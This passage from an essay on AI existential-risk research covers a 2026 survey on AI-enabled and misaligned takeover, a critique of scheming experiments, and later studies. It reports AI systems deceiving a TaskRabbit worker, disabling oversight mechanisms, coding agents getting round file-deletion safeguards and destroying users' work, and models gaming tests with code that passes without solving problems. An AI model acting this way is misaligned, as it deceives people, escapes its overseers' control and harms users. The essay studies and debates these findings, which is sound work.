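Researchers' opinions changed before the focus of their work did. Clarke and his colleagues noted that the *Superintelligence* scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. The criticism that the field is uniform is therefore more accurate for its early years than for 2020.

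### What leaders wanted in 2026

The Summit on Existential Security asked its attendees in February 2026 which risks deserved more or fewer resources. Of the 59 whose answers are public, 43 (73%) wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", ratings averaged +0.78 for this risk and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI.

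The second figure comes from a question about changes to the present allocation, so leaders could have considered misaligned AI the worst danger and still thought it already got its share. People who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned quite strongly towards less.

Jan Kulveit, who had objected to the choice of guests, was also unimpressed by the enthusiasm for work on human takeover. He said the organisers had recommended memos that promoted this priority, so conformity could explain part of the result. An organiser replied that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that memos about the dangers of obedient AI did very well. The votes show that the idea was popular but not whether people had reached it independently, so the new priority could have spread through the network in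 the same way as the old one.

Human takeover scenarios still have a single actor seizing control, though the actor is human rather than an AI. In Critch's production web and Kulveit's gradual disempowerment, no single actor seizes control.

### Scheming and the lessons of ape language

Researchers say an AI is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A single misaligned agent would have to scheme to get past its developers, so experiments on scheming are the closest thing to a direct test of the single-agent picture. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued that these experiments were repeating the mistakes of an earlier field.

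In the 1960s and 1970s several psychologists thought they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The researchers lived with their animals, loved them, and wrote down the most impressive moments. Then Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed and analysed it statistically. Funding for the field collapsed after he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim, and that Nim mostly strung signs together until he got an orange or a tickle.

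Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute find four similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, vague theory, and exaggerated interpretation. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story seldom add that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, the experimenters told models to achieve a goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered, then counted it as scheming when some of them disabled an oversight mechanism. The critics suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, in which a model has orders to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two.

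The critics also write that most of the papers come from a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" that has argued that superhuman AI could arrive soon, and that this creates a constant risk of groupthink. They don't measure this risk, and a shared background can't show that a particular result is wrong. But it is a good reason to want controls, because even sincere researchers need them, as Washoe's trainers did. The critics add that not every fault applies to every paper, and that they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

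One researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed that nobody can measure a model's natural tendencies without controls, but he thought the critics had overlooked other purposes of the experiments. For example, a single counterexample refutes a company's claim that its model always follows certain rules, however contrived the test. He also rejected the complaint about words such as "believe" and "want". He argued that avoiding them would make the papers much harder for lay readers to understand and no more scientific, and that if a model plays a character, it makes sense to describe that character's beliefs and desires. Someone who replied to him added that deceiving a person means trying to make them believe something false, so any definition of deception has to mention beliefs.

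Later studies have answered some of the criticism. When Apollo Research edited the reasoning a model writes before it acts to remove thoughts about being tested, the rate of scheming rose from 13% to 24%. When the researchers inserted such thoughts, it fell by a quarter. Critics had asked for this kind of comparison, and it suggests that ordinary tests can make models look safer than they are. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn reports that training against scheming greatly reduced it but did not eliminate it. *SchemeArena* (2026) distinguishes whether a model schemes of its own accord from whether it can carry out a scheme when someone guides it, which earlier work often conflated. The models it tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old.

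*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for scheming outside the laboratory, in more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X. It found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Some coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files, and their users lost important work. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing use of AI agents might explain some of it. None of the incidents was catastrophic, and in many the AI disobeyed openly, which is not scheming in the strict sense.

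These studies make it harder to dismiss scheming as something that experimenters put into their prompts. They give less support to the idea of an agent with a lasting goal of its own. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how much of a model's error is consistent. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always says 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that says 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 10, so all of its error comes from variance. For squared errors, the measure of incoherence is

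incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first. The effect of model size on incoherence varied between experiments, so larger models will not necessarily become coherent. Hägele and colleagues expect AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a misaligned goal.

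Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes something between the two. Current models often cheat to score well on tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Redwood finds this behaviour still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a system that aims for a high score. Such a system would have a goal of its own, though a much less ambitious one than the systems in the early stories had.

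### What still gets studied

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that two dangers had motivated most work on existential risk from AI: deliberate misuse, and misaligned systems that suddenly try to seize power. Researchers from these networks have moved away from the single misaligned agent in their forecasts, but much of their work still addresses the second danger. Apollo tests whether models scheme, and Redwood studies how to control models that might.

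A likely reason for this focus is that single models are easier to study. A researcher can test one model for deception this week, but nobody can run an experiment on an economy full of AI companies. AI companies are also more clearly responsible for their own models than for how everyone's models interact. A person can spend years testing single models while thinking that the worst danger lies elsewhere, just as most of the 2020 respondents doubted the best-known scenario in their own field.

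Money is harder to trace, because a grant to MATS or Constellation pays for people with several of these pictures in mind, and the Summit survey recorded what leaders wanted rather than what anyone had spent. When Summit attendees chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% picked technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of fourteen. Advocacy and policy work ranked near the top.

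Research on multi-agent risk is also growing outside the network. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate type of risk that involves many agents and no single defining event. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) covers the subject at length, including how agents can fail when they interact. It starts from the premise that organisations are already deploying AI agents rapidly.
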